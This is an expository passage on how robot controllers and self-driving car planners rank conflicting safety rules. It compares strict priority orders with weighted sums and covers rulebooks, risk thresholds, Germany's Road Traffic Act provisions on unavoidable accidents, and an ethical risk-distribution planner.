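A sudden change in a motor command can shake a robot or throw a walking robot off balance. Strict ranking does not always cause a sudden change when a constraint becomes possible or impossible to satisfy. In the shelf example, suppose the person slows down so that the requirement on u_x falls gradually from 1.5 to 0.9. The command stays at 1 until the requirement drops below 1, then decreases gradually with it.

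Dropping an impossible constraint, as some refinery controllers do, would make the robot's commanded speed jump. If the robot had to retreat at 0.99 metres per second to avoid the person, it would do so. If it had to retreat at 1.01 metres per second, which is above its limit, the controller would drop that constraint and the robot would stand still as the person approached.

Escande and colleagues prove that the ranked command changes smoothly as long as the constraints do, with one exception. It can jump when the directions of two constraints line up. Suppose a person's constraint requires u_x ≥ 0, and a cart approaching from the opposite side has a lower-ranked constraint

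u_x + ε·u_y ≤ −1

where ε is zero if the cart is exactly opposite the person. At ε = 0.01, the best the robot can do for the cart's constraint is to move sideways at full speed, with u_y = −1. That reduces the violation from 1 to 0.99. At ε = −0.01, the best command is u_y = 1. As the cart crosses the line, the robot swings from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other, for an improvement of 1 percent.

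The swing follows from the strict order. Staying near the nominal command ranks last, so it gives way to even a tiny improvement in anything ranked higher. A program that instead gave the cart's squared violation a weight of 10 would move the robot sideways at only 0.1 metres per second.

To address irregular commands, Arnström and Garofalo add a small penalty, ρ²‖u‖², at every level. This makes the answer unique, but a small ρ hardly reduces the swing. At ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, the robot still moves sideways at full speed. With ρ = 0.3 it moves at only 0.11 metres per second, but the ranking is no longer strict. The robot then misses a constraint of u ≥ 1 by 0.08, even though it could satisfy it. Arnström and Garofalo say that a small enough penalty leaves the minimum violation unchanged. With squared violations this is only approximately true, although the shortfall at ρ = 0.01 is just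 0.0001.

Jumps also occur when the list of constraints or their order changes. Swapping the person and the shelf in the first example moves u_x from 1 to 0.2 in a single step. *ControlIt!* (2015), which presents a software framework for controlling a robot's whole body, reports a jump in the torque signal when the robot switched tasks. It describes the jump as harmless for an upper body handling objects but likely to cause trouble for walking. The remedy was to phase in the new command gradually.

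Others smooth the change inside the optimisation. *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) replaces a sudden switch between two programs with a single program that moves gradually from one barrier constraint to the next. *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities* (2023) describes earlier work that added gradual transitions to hierarchical quadratic programming and tested them on a seven-joint robot. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Task Execution and Prioritization* (2020) uses one program instead of a series, partly because swapping priorities makes commands jump.

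*Closing the Motion Execution Gap* (2026) describes a controller for robots whose constraints may change at every control step. The controller plans a short way ahead and limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It resolves conflicts between task constraints by weight rather than in a strict order. Every task constraint has slack, so the controller can violate it, but the penalty for doing so is about a hundred times the penalty for using joint velocity to satisfy it.

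All of these methods delay the robot's full response. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres during a half-second transition. Gradual changes suit tasks and low-ranked constraints, but a constraint that protects a person who has just appeared should take effect at once, even if that makes the motion rough.

### What a relaxed constraint no longer guarantees

Once the controller relaxes a barrier constraint, it can no longer guarantee that constraint. The bound from the section on slack variables still applies, so h cannot fall below −δ_max/γ, but this bound may be too loose to be useful. In Maithani and colleagues' hardest simulations, γ was 1 and the slack reached 0.56 metres per second, so under the bound the arm could still come up to 56 centimetres closer than the required distance.

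They also show that capping the slack limits how close the arm may come to a low-ranked obstacle. In a simulation with a two-joint arm, a high cap led to a collision with that obstacle. But a low cap can make the program infeasible again, which is the problem the slack was meant to solve.

The size of a violation is also a poor measure of the danger. In the first example, the requirement u_x ≥ 1.5 could arise when a person is still a metre beyond the required distance and walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the gain is a cautious 0.1. The controller would then drive the robot towards the shelf at full speed to reduce a shortfall that is not yet dangerous. With a gain of 4, the robot could satisfy both constraints for another 0.4 seconds, and if the person stopped in that time, it would never need to approach the shelf too fast. But if the person kept walking, they would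 come too close after about 0.9 seconds instead of 1.7. Engineers therefore need to check the gains before they trust a ranking, because a badly tuned constraint at the top can override a well-tuned one below it.

A controller that applies its ranking separately at each step also cannot accept a small violation now to avoid a larger one later. To do that, it has to rank whole trajectories, as some self-driving cars do.

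## Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A trajectory is the path a car will follow over the next few seconds, together with its speed at each point. A planner that compares whole trajectories can, for example, let the car briefly cross a lane marking to get past a stationary lorry. When every trajectory breaks some rule, the planner needs a way to choose the best one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used by nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with a measure of how badly it is violated, together with a priority relation among them.

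The measure of violation is zero for a trajectory that complies with the rule and grows as the violation gets worse. The simplest measure for a speed limit of 45 km/h would be 0 for a car that never exceeds the limit and 1 for any other car. But if a car had to exceed the limit briefly, slowing down again would not reduce its violation, which would stay at 1. Censi and colleagues instead measure how long the car is above the limit, or multiply that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid a collision.

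Unlike a barrier QP, a rulebook always has a solution, because it only compares trajectories that the car can actually drive. However bad these are, at least one has no better alternative. Censi and colleagues therefore use no concept of infeasibility.

The priority relation can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if it makes up for every rule it violates more by violating some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and has four trajectories:

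- *a* stops behind the obstacle.
- *b* stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle.
- *c* crosses the lane boundary and passes at a safe distance.
- *d* does the same as *c* but takes a longer path.

The rulebook ranks the rule against getting stuck highest and the preference for short paths lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from obstacles rank in between, and neither outranks the other. Under this ranking, trajectory *a* is the worst, and *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter. Trajectories *b* and *c* are not comparable, because *b* is worse on clearance and *c* is worse on lane keeping. If a developer ranks lane keeping above clearance, *b* becomes the best trajectory. With the opposite ranking, *c* is the best.

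Censi and colleagues deliberately leave some priorities unspecified, so that a general rulebook can set the important ones and a local rulebook can add the rest. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule higher up could reverse an existing preference.

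If every rule has its own rank, the comparison is lexicographic. Minimum-violation planning, a method from 2013, compared trajectories this way, typically by how long they broke each rule. Rulebooks added a separate measure for each rule and the option of leaving rules unranked.

### Five ways past a broken-down vehicle

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) work through a similar scene with a complete ranking in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. A vehicle has broken down in the car's lane. The car should avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order of priority. For each of five trajectories, the table gives the level of violation and a score explained below.

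| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*: passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| *a*: passes but does not return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| *c*: gets furthest but does not return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| *e*: stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| *d*: stays in the lane and hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

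The planner first compares collisions. Only *d* has one, so it ranks last regardless of the other rules. The planner then compares progress among the remaining four and puts *e* fourth. The other three are equal on progress, so the planner compares them on lane keeping and chooses *b*. If lane keeping ranked above progress, the planner would choose *e*, and the car would wait behind the broken-down vehicle.

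Trajectories *a* and *b* go equally far out of the lane, so a measure based only on the largest deviation would give them the same score. Halder and colleagues therefore combine the size of a violation with its duration, using a weight that sets how much each matters. Designers who rank the rules strictly still have to choose between short and small violations, as described in the section on chemical plants, but they make that choice when they define the measure for each rule.

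### Why no single score reproduces the order

Most optimisation software minimises a single number, usually a weighted sum. For the five trajectories above, weights of 3, 2 and 1 give totals of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 11, which is the correct order.

The violations in the table are whole numbers, but distances and durations vary continuously, and fixed weights cannot in general reproduce the strict order for continuous values. Suppose one trajectory violates the higher-ranked rule by 3.005 and the lower-ranked rule by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. The strict order prefers the first trajectory because it is better by 0.001 on the higher-ranked rule. A weighted sum agrees only if the higher-ranked rule's weight is more than 98,000 times the other. For any fixed weights, the weighted sum can disagree with the strict order if the difference on the higher-ranked rule is small enough.

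A more complicated formula cannot solve this problem either. The proof, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954, needs only two rules:

1. Suppose some score reproduces the order. For every possible violation x of the first rule, compare a trajectory with violations (x, 0) to one with violations (x, 1). The second is worse, so its score is higher, and there is a gap between the two scores.
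2. If x is larger, both trajectories are worse than any with a smaller x. The gaps for different values of x therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so every x has a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, which is a contradiction.

The proof rules out a score for the whole order, but in a particular problem, weights may still select the same best trajectory as the strict order. The weights that Vada and colleagues computed for the fractionator do this because they only have to separate the finitely many corner solutions of a linear program. Halder and colleagues note that equivalent weights exist under special assumptions, such as linearity, convexity or rules that a trajectory either keeps or breaks. Driving problems rarely satisfy these assumptions.

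### Coarser violations and a single number

The proof depends on violations that can take any value. Halder and colleagues avoid its conclusion by sorting each violation into a limited number of levels. In the broken-down-vehicle scene, collision has levels 0 and 1, progress has levels 0 to 6, and lane keeping has levels 0 to 3. In binary, these need one, three and two digits. The planner writes the digits side by side, with the highest-ranked rule first. For trajectory *d*, the digits 1, 100 and 00 form 110000, which is 48 in decimal.

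This technique, called bit-shifting, amounts to using fixed weights of 32, 4 and 1. The weights work because the levels have an upper limit. The worst possible violations of progress and lane keeping add up to 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, which is always less than the 32 for a collision.

Coarsening can change the order of the trajectories. Trajectory *c* gets slightly further than *a*, so a strict order on the exact violations would rank it above *a*. But both trajectories have progress violations between 5 and 7, which share a level, so their order depends on lane keeping and *a* ranks higher. This is arguably an improvement, since few passengers would want the car to stay out of its lane to gain a metre or two. However, small differences still matter at the edge of a level. Progress violations of 6.99 and 7.01 fall into different levels, so that difference of 0.02 outweighs any difference in lane keeping.

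Halder and colleagues measured the effect of coarsening on a simple simulated system with eight conflicting rules, for which they could compute the exact answer. In one example, they divided violations from 0 to 10 into five levels above zero for each rule, and the coarse solution violated the rules by an average of 0.9 more than necessary. Over 10,000 random versions of the problem, this error fell as the number of levels rose.

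They then tested the planner on 1,750 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. The planner had twelve ranked rules, beginning with the car's physical limits, collisions and making way for ambulances, and ending with comfort and punctuality. The first two rules were yes-or-no and the others each had 32 levels, so the score was a 52-bit number. The planner looks for a low score by generating many random trajectories and concentrating on the most promising, so it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

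In one scene, the car is about to turn left at a busy intersection when an ambulance approaches from behind. The rule to let the ambulance pass outranks the rule to stay in the lane, so the car leaves its lane and returns once the ambulance has passed. When an impatient driver cuts in front, the car brakes hard and then follows at a distance.

The planner took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a trajectory. Solving the rules level by level, as the ranked robot controllers do, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3 percent of the scenes. In the rest, the two methods' solutions were almost equally good. This is weak evidence against level-by-level solving in general, because Halder and colleagues wrote the level-by-level solver themselves, and it discarded every random trajectory that did not exactly match the best result found so far for each higher-ranked rule. Arnström and Garofalo's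 solver, which works on simpler problems, always finds an answer if the top constraints allow one.

Even 0.38 seconds, measured on a powerful workstation, is too slow for the simulated car, which makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds. The planner is meant only for when the car's normal planner cannot satisfy every rule. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic check approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the car would carry out a backup manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

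### Small risks that outweigh everything else

The main objection to a strict order is that even a tiny reduction in a top-ranked risk outweighs any loss on lower-ranked rules. This is not a problem in the scene with the broken-down vehicle, because four of the five trajectories have a collision violation of exactly zero. The planner assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed, so it predicts either a collision or none.

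Real traffic is uncertain, and two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk of a collision. If a planner ranks this risk first, its lower-ranked rules will therefore have almost no effect. It would choose the safer trajectory even if that trajectory reduced the risk by only one in a billion and took an hour longer. Driving a little slower usually reduces the risk a little, so the car would crawl or perhaps not move at all. The robot in the previous section had the same problem when it changed direction at full speed for a 1 percent improvement.

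A strict order can also be hard to defend when the top-ranked rule is not about the amount of harm. Censi and colleagues describe a car that cannot stop in time and must either hit an obstacle in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their example rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. That may well be the right choice here, but the same ranking would make the car accept a severe collision caused by someone else to avoid a light one that is its own fault. German law ranks harms differently, as the next section explains.

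### Thresholds for acceptable risk

Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who worked on the original rulebooks, proposes to ignore differences between risks that are small enough. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The planner compares trajectories by their excess risk:

excess risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

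All trajectories with a risk at or below the threshold have an excess of zero. They are equally acceptable under that rule, so the lower-ranked rules determine the choice between them.

The risk measure turns a range of possible violations into one number. This number can be the average violation, the worst case, or the value at risk, which is the level that the violation has a chosen probability, such as 99.9 percent, of staying within. It can also be the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is roughly the average violation in the worst few percent of cases.

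The paper's example shows how much this choice matters. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and one of the pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead might step into the road. The rule against hitting pedestrians ranks first, and its violation is measured as the square of the speed at impact. Lane keeping comes second, and traffic flow and comfort come last, with neither ranked above the other.

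| What the car does | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Average violation | Worst case | Lower-ranked rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Brakes gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Moves 1 metre out of its lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Braking gently makes a collision less severe, but also more likely, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is giving way. Gentle braking is therefore riskier than keeping the same speed if the planner measures risk by the average harm across possible outcomes, but safer if it uses the worst case.

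With the same ranking of rules, any of the four actions can be best. If the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 0.1 percent, the car keeps its speed. If the designer accepts no collision risk, the car leaves its lane when a 1-metre deviation is acceptable and brakes hard when it is not. If the designer uses the worst case with a threshold between 175 and 225 and does not accept the deviation, the car brakes gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in general.

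So it matters who sets the threshold. Censi and colleagues would like national regulations, based on public debate, to set the priorities between rules. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator might supply the rulebook and the system's designer would then add the risk measures and thresholds. But a regulator who required cars to rank pedestrians first but set no threshold would leave the manufacturer to decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable, which in the example matters more than the ranking.

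### Merging between two cars

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, later tested the thresholds in a simulated merge on a highway. A car has five seconds to move into the next lane, between one car in front and another behind. All three start at about 15 metres per second. The rules are, in order:

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Do not overlap with either car | 0.015 metres of overlap |
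| Do not make the car behind brake | Braking of 2.75 metres per second squared |
| Keep three seconds from both cars | 2 seconds too close |
| Accelerate, brake and steer gently | None |

The planner uses CVaR for the first three rules. It estimates the risk of each candidate path by simulating many versions of the other two drivers, some of which react late, weakly or not at all. To find the best path, it divides the space of possible paths into boxes, computes bounds on the risk within each box, and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best path.

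The starting path ignored the other cars. Its collision risk was already below the threshold, but in the worst cases it made the driver behind brake at an average of 3.03 metres per second squared, an excess of 0.28. The planner found a path with no excess braking in 0.66 milliseconds. Some later candidates made the driver behind brake even less, but the planner did not prefer them for that, so it went on to compare paths on headway and comfort. It reached its final path within 22 milliseconds of the 50 allowed.

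These times exclude the simulations of the other drivers, which the planner requested in about 370 rounds per merge. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network would usually replace these simulations in practice. The limits on risk within each box depend on how quickly the risk can change from one path to the next. The experiment used an estimate of this rate from random samples, with a safety factor, so the limits are not strictly guaranteed to hold.

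Some thresholds are generous. At 15 metres per second, the car would need 90 metres of free space to keep a three-second gap from both neighbours, but there are only about 71. The test also fixes where the merge ends, so if the car behind holds its speed, it ends up about 1.45 seconds behind the merging car, a little under half the required gap. The threshold allows a shortfall of 2 seconds, so the excess is still zero. The ranked list alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the car keeps a three-second gap whenever the more important rules allow it.

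The collision threshold is harder to interpret. An average overlap of 1.5 centimetres in the worst cases could mean a light scrape in all of them, or an overlap of 30 centimetres in one out of twenty and none in the rest. The threshold also does not depend on speed, unlike the kinetic energy measure Censi and colleagues suggested.

The original objection still applies just above a threshold. If one path makes the driver behind brake at 2.75 and another at 2.76, and only the first is within the threshold, the planner chooses it however much worse it is on headway and comfort. If no path meets the threshold, the planner must minimise the risk completely before considering anything else, as it would without a threshold. Thresholds therefore work well in ordinary driving, where acceptable paths exist, but change little in an emergency. The merging test does not show how the planner behaves in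 an emergency, because the collision risk was acceptable from the start and the planner quickly found a path with acceptable braking.

### The case for weights

A weighted sum has no such threshold. Braking of 2.76 is penalized slightly more than braking of 2.75, and a modest gain in headway can offset the difference. The weights set how much delay or discomfort a given reduction in risk is worth. A planner that refuses to trade safety for anything else does not drive as people do. Anyone who drives to work accepts a small risk of a crash to save time, and a government that sets a speed limit above walking pace makes the same trade for everybody.

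Weights are also easier than ranks to fit to data. An engineer can record human drivers and search for the weights under which their trajectories score best, adjusting each one gradually. Ranks cannot change gradually, because swapping two changes the behaviour all at once. Halder and colleagues, who favour a strict order, acknowledge that weights are easy to build into an optimisation problem.

Their main complaint is that weights depend heavily on the scene, so engineers have to spend a lot of time tuning them. They cite earlier studies for this and did not test a weighted planner. In the broken-down-vehicle scene, weights of 3 for collision, 2 for progress and 1 for lane keeping ranked all five trajectories correctly, but the same weights can fail in another scene. For example, the car might be able to avoid a collision only by leaving its lane and stopping there, with a progress violation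 of 6 and a lane violation of 3. That trajectory would score 15. A trajectory that hits something but makes good progress, with violations of 1 for collision, 1 for progress and 0 for lane keeping, would score only 5, so the weighted planner would choose the collision.

A collision weight above 13 would fix this scene, but another scene might need a higher one. Weights high enough for every scene exist only if violations have an upper limit, in which case bit-shifting is one way to calculate them. The planner of Halder and colleagues minimises a weighted sum whose weights are large enough to preserve the ranking, so the two camps differ less than they seem to. They still disagree about whether enough progress or comfort should ever outweigh a small increase in the risk of a collision.

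Halder and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose one trajectory violates two rules by 0 and 10, a second by 6 and 6, and a third by 10 and 0. With any positive weights, either the first or the third scores better than the second. This is a weakness of weighted sums, but a strict order would not choose the second trajectory either.

Fitting weights to data also has limits. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so they provide plenty of evidence about how drivers trade comfort against speed but little about the right weight for a collision. Wongpiromsarn also cites preference data showing that people disagree about the best way to drive, so weights fitted to all of them may not match any one person's preferences.

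Rulebooks can use both weighted sums and learning from data. Censi and colleagues allow a weighted sum of rules that have equal rank, and Wongpiromsarn's merging planner uses one to combine discomfort from acceleration and steering. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some quantities from local driving data, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle, while ranking the safety rules above them. Bad data could then make the car pass too close to a parked van or too far from it, but could not make it choose a trajectory that is worse on a safety rule.

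## German law on unavoidable accidents with driverless cars

Censi and colleagues wanted national regulations to set the priorities between a car's rules. Germany did this for unavoidable accidents in 2021, when it added driverless cars to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), whose current text the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes online. The new provisions cover cars that operate without a driver inside an approved area. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

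- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, "wobei der Schutz menschlichen Lebens die höchste Priorität besitzt" (with the protection of human life having the highest priority). Legal interests are the things the law protects, such as life, health and property.
- If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may apply "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics).

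The order therefore depends on what the car would harm. The example rulebook in the previous section instead ranked collisions that are the car's fault above those that others cause.

### From the Ethics Commission to the Act

Most of this comes from the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report with 20 rules. The transport minister appointed the commission's 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop. The Act took over some of the rules almost word for word. Others appear only in the implementing ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022, last amended in May 2026), and some appear in neither text.

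| Ethics Commission | Current law |
|---|---|
| Rules 2 and 5: reduce harm, and drive so that dilemmas do not arise | Act: the system must aim to avoid and reduce harm |
| Rule 7: human life comes first, and the car should accept damage to animals or property to prevent injury | Act: human life has the highest priority |
| Rule 8: nobody can standardise a choice between one life and another | No rule for choosing between lives |
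| Rule 9: no distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution | Act: no weighting by personal characteristics |
| Rule 9: no offsetting of victims, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Not in the Act or the ordinance |
| Rule 9: people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not | Ordinance, in part: protection of others may not rank below protection of the occupants |
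| Rule 19: the car must reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency | Act: the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition |

Rule 8 helps explain why the law does not say which life to save. The commission notes that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find that the driver was not culpable. The court decides this afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and the commission doubts that anyone can program such judgements in advance.

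### The provision as a controller's order

An engineer could translate the provision into this ranking:

1. Danger to human life, with everyone counted alike
2. Injury to people
3. Harm to animals
4. Damage to property

The Act specifies only which interest ranks highest. The rest of the ranking is an interpretation of the duty to consider how important each interest is. It follows the commission, which would rank highly developed animals above property if the damage is simple and calculable.

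Suppose a child runs into the road and the car cannot stop in time. It can brake in its lane and hit the child, swerve left into a parked car, or swerve right and hit a dog. The ranking rules out hitting the child. If neither swerve endangers anyone, the car hits the parked car.

The list omits progress because section 1e covers it separately. If the car can continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition, stopping in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. The planner in the previous section drove around a broken-down vehicle because progress outranked lane keeping. If crossing the lane marking were illegal, a German driverless car would have to stop, propose a way past and send data to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the car. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the car must check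 it and stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone.

### What the order leaves open

Under a strict order, even a tiny risk to life outweighs everything ranked below it. An empty driverless van would therefore have to hit an expensive machine that had fallen off a lorry if swerving into the next lane had a one in ten million chance of killing someone.

It is unclear whether the law requires this. The clause that puts life first applies to unavoidable harm (*Schädigung*), while the clause on personal characteristics applies to unavoidable danger (*Gefährdung*). A manufacturer could therefore argue that a remote risk does not trigger the ranking. The ordinance partly supports this reading, because it requires the car to weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected. But it also requires the car to follow section 1e when weighing them, and it sets no threshold for an acceptable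 risk. The only number in that provision is the maximum braking rate the car must assume for other moving vehicles, 10 metres per second squared.

The ordinance comes closer to setting a threshold in its rules for approving operating areas, under which driverless cars may not endanger people significantly beyond the usual risk of local traffic. This limits the operation's overall risk, but an engineer cannot derive from it how much risk a single swerve may carry.

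Damage to property can also endanger people later. The Ethics Commission cites an oil spill from a road tanker and a collision that cuts off a large city's electricity. It admits these cases cast doubt on a general rule that puts people before property. It kept the rule because no car can yet predict such consequences, while engineers can implement the rule now and it should reduce harm in most accidents.

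The law also does not settle whether the number of people matters. The commission rejects sacrificing one person to save several, citing the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But the commission thinks that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduces everyone's risk equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so the programming is in each person's interest, much as compulsory vaccination can be even though it harms a few people.

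These two positions are hard to combine. If a car is heading for five people and could swerve into one person who was not in danger, the ban on offsetting weighs against swerving. But a policy of swerving in such cases might lower everyone's risk, judged before anyone knows who will be in danger. The commission was more open to counting lives when everyone concerned is already in danger, but its members disagreed and asked for more research.

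A programmer cannot leave the choice between two trajectories open, because the car will follow some trajectory even if the law treats them as incomparable. The choice may then depend on a default, such as staying in the lane. Similarly, when the barrier QP in the first section is infeasible, the solver's default could become the safety decision.

The ordinance forbids a car from prioritising the protection of its occupants over that of people outside it, but allows it to treat both equally or to favour the people outside. The commission likewise says that no one has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, but that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It does not resolve its own example of a car on a hillside road that must either drive over a cliff with its occupant or head towards several children.

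Finally, the car has to identify what it might hit. The ordinance requires it to recognise people, animals and objects as well as current technology allows, but does not specify how certain the identification must be. Suppose the software gives an object a 2 percent chance of being a person and a 98 percent chance of being a cardboard box. A car that acts on the most likely label may drive over the object to avoid scraping a parked car, while one that ranks the risk to life first will scrape the parked car. Both designs put people before property, but only the second takes into account the small chance that the object is a person. The accident in Tempe, described in a later section, shows how much can depend on classification.

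### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) starts from the risks a car creates for other people on every trip. A car that overtakes a cyclist closely saves its passengers time but puts the cyclist at risk, even if they don't collide. The paper's planner distributes such risks using a weighted combination of ethical principles.

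The planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner uses the highest value along the trajectory. The harm estimate comes from American accident data and depends on the area of impact and on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the paper's formula gives a speed change of 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car.

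The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no valid alternative. Among valid trajectories, the planner adds up the costs of risk, travel time and discomfort. If none is valid, it considers only risk. The cost of risk combines four principles:

- The Bayes principle lowers the average risk across all road users.
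- The equality principle lowers the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin principle lowers the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to risks borne by people who caused them, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The discount is never complete.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. For each group of road users, they looked at the 100 highest risks. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but the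 ethical planner substantially reduced the highest risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in cars, because a collision harms them more.

The accidents in the simulations give weaker support, because the total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. It also weighted the principles equally, as an example rather than a recommendation.

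### Objections to both approaches

Equal weights can make the planner increase one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. For example, one trajectory might give a cyclist a risk of 1 percent and the car's occupant none. The average risk is 0.5 percent and the difference is 1 percent, for a total of 1.5. Another trajectory might give both people a risk of 1 percent, so the average is 1 and the difference is 0, for a total of 1. If nothing else differs, the planner chooses the second trajectory because its total is lower. Setting the equality weight below half the Bayes weight prevents this for any number of road users, provided responsibility doesn't affect the choice.

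Equal weights also do not give the principles equal influence. The maximin cost is the greatest possible harm raised to a power γ, regardless of how likely that harm is. If γ is 2, a harm of 0.5 contributes 0.25, far more than a typical risk of a fraction of a percent. The contribution falls to 0.001 only when γ is about 10.

The responsibility principle is also open to dispute. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that it is fair and would discourage people from stepping in front of driverless cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. They concede that a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. The principle would also discount children more often than adults if children break traffic rules more often, even though the software never considers age.

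Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to be set by social consensus, but they also suggest that preferences might differ between countries, cultures or even individual users. In Germany, a setting that let passengers put their own safety first would break the ordinance's rule on bystanders.

Geisslinger and colleagues could reply that the law's ranking avoids such problems only because it settles fewer questions. It applies once harm is unavoidable, when the car's speed and its distance from the cyclist are already set. The Ethics Commission says cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, but it gives no measure for comparing one person's risk with another's. A defender of the ranking can answer that its main instruction is easy to check. If a car hits a child to spare a parked vehicle, its programming is wrong, whatever weights the manufacturer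 chose.

The two approaches also overlap. The planner's harm estimate leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender, and the planner ignores time and comfort when no trajectory is valid. A car using the planner would therefore put people before property in an emergency. But the planner's harm scale is based on the probability of serious injury, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately do not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The Act gives life the highest priority, so the planner would probably need a separate estimate of the risk of death to comply.

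Later work addresses whose risk a planner should minimise. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a 2026 paper, proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. According to the paper, earlier planners did not take these perspectives into account. Such a planner could assess a manoeuvre from the cyclist's perspective as well as the passenger's, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

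### Rules outside Germany

The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, resemble the German ones. When a vehicle cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or prioritise people inside it over people outside. It should also take road users' vulnerability into account, which matches an EU expert group's recommendation, listed by Mladenović (2021), to redress inequalities in vulnerability. The passage on critical situations requires vehicles to minimise risks to people but does not explicitly rank life above property. It also does not settle whether a car may steer towards a smaller group to spare a larger one.

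Some other rules set a general level of safety but do not rank harms in unavoidable accidents. A United Nations framework document, quoted by Geisslinger and colleagues, requires that automated vehicles "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Arizona's 2021 law requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails.

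## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has had an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with a backup manoeuvre. The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The manoeuvre has to begin while it can still prevent the crash, whereas the German rules apply once a car can no longer avoid all harm and has to choose what to spare.

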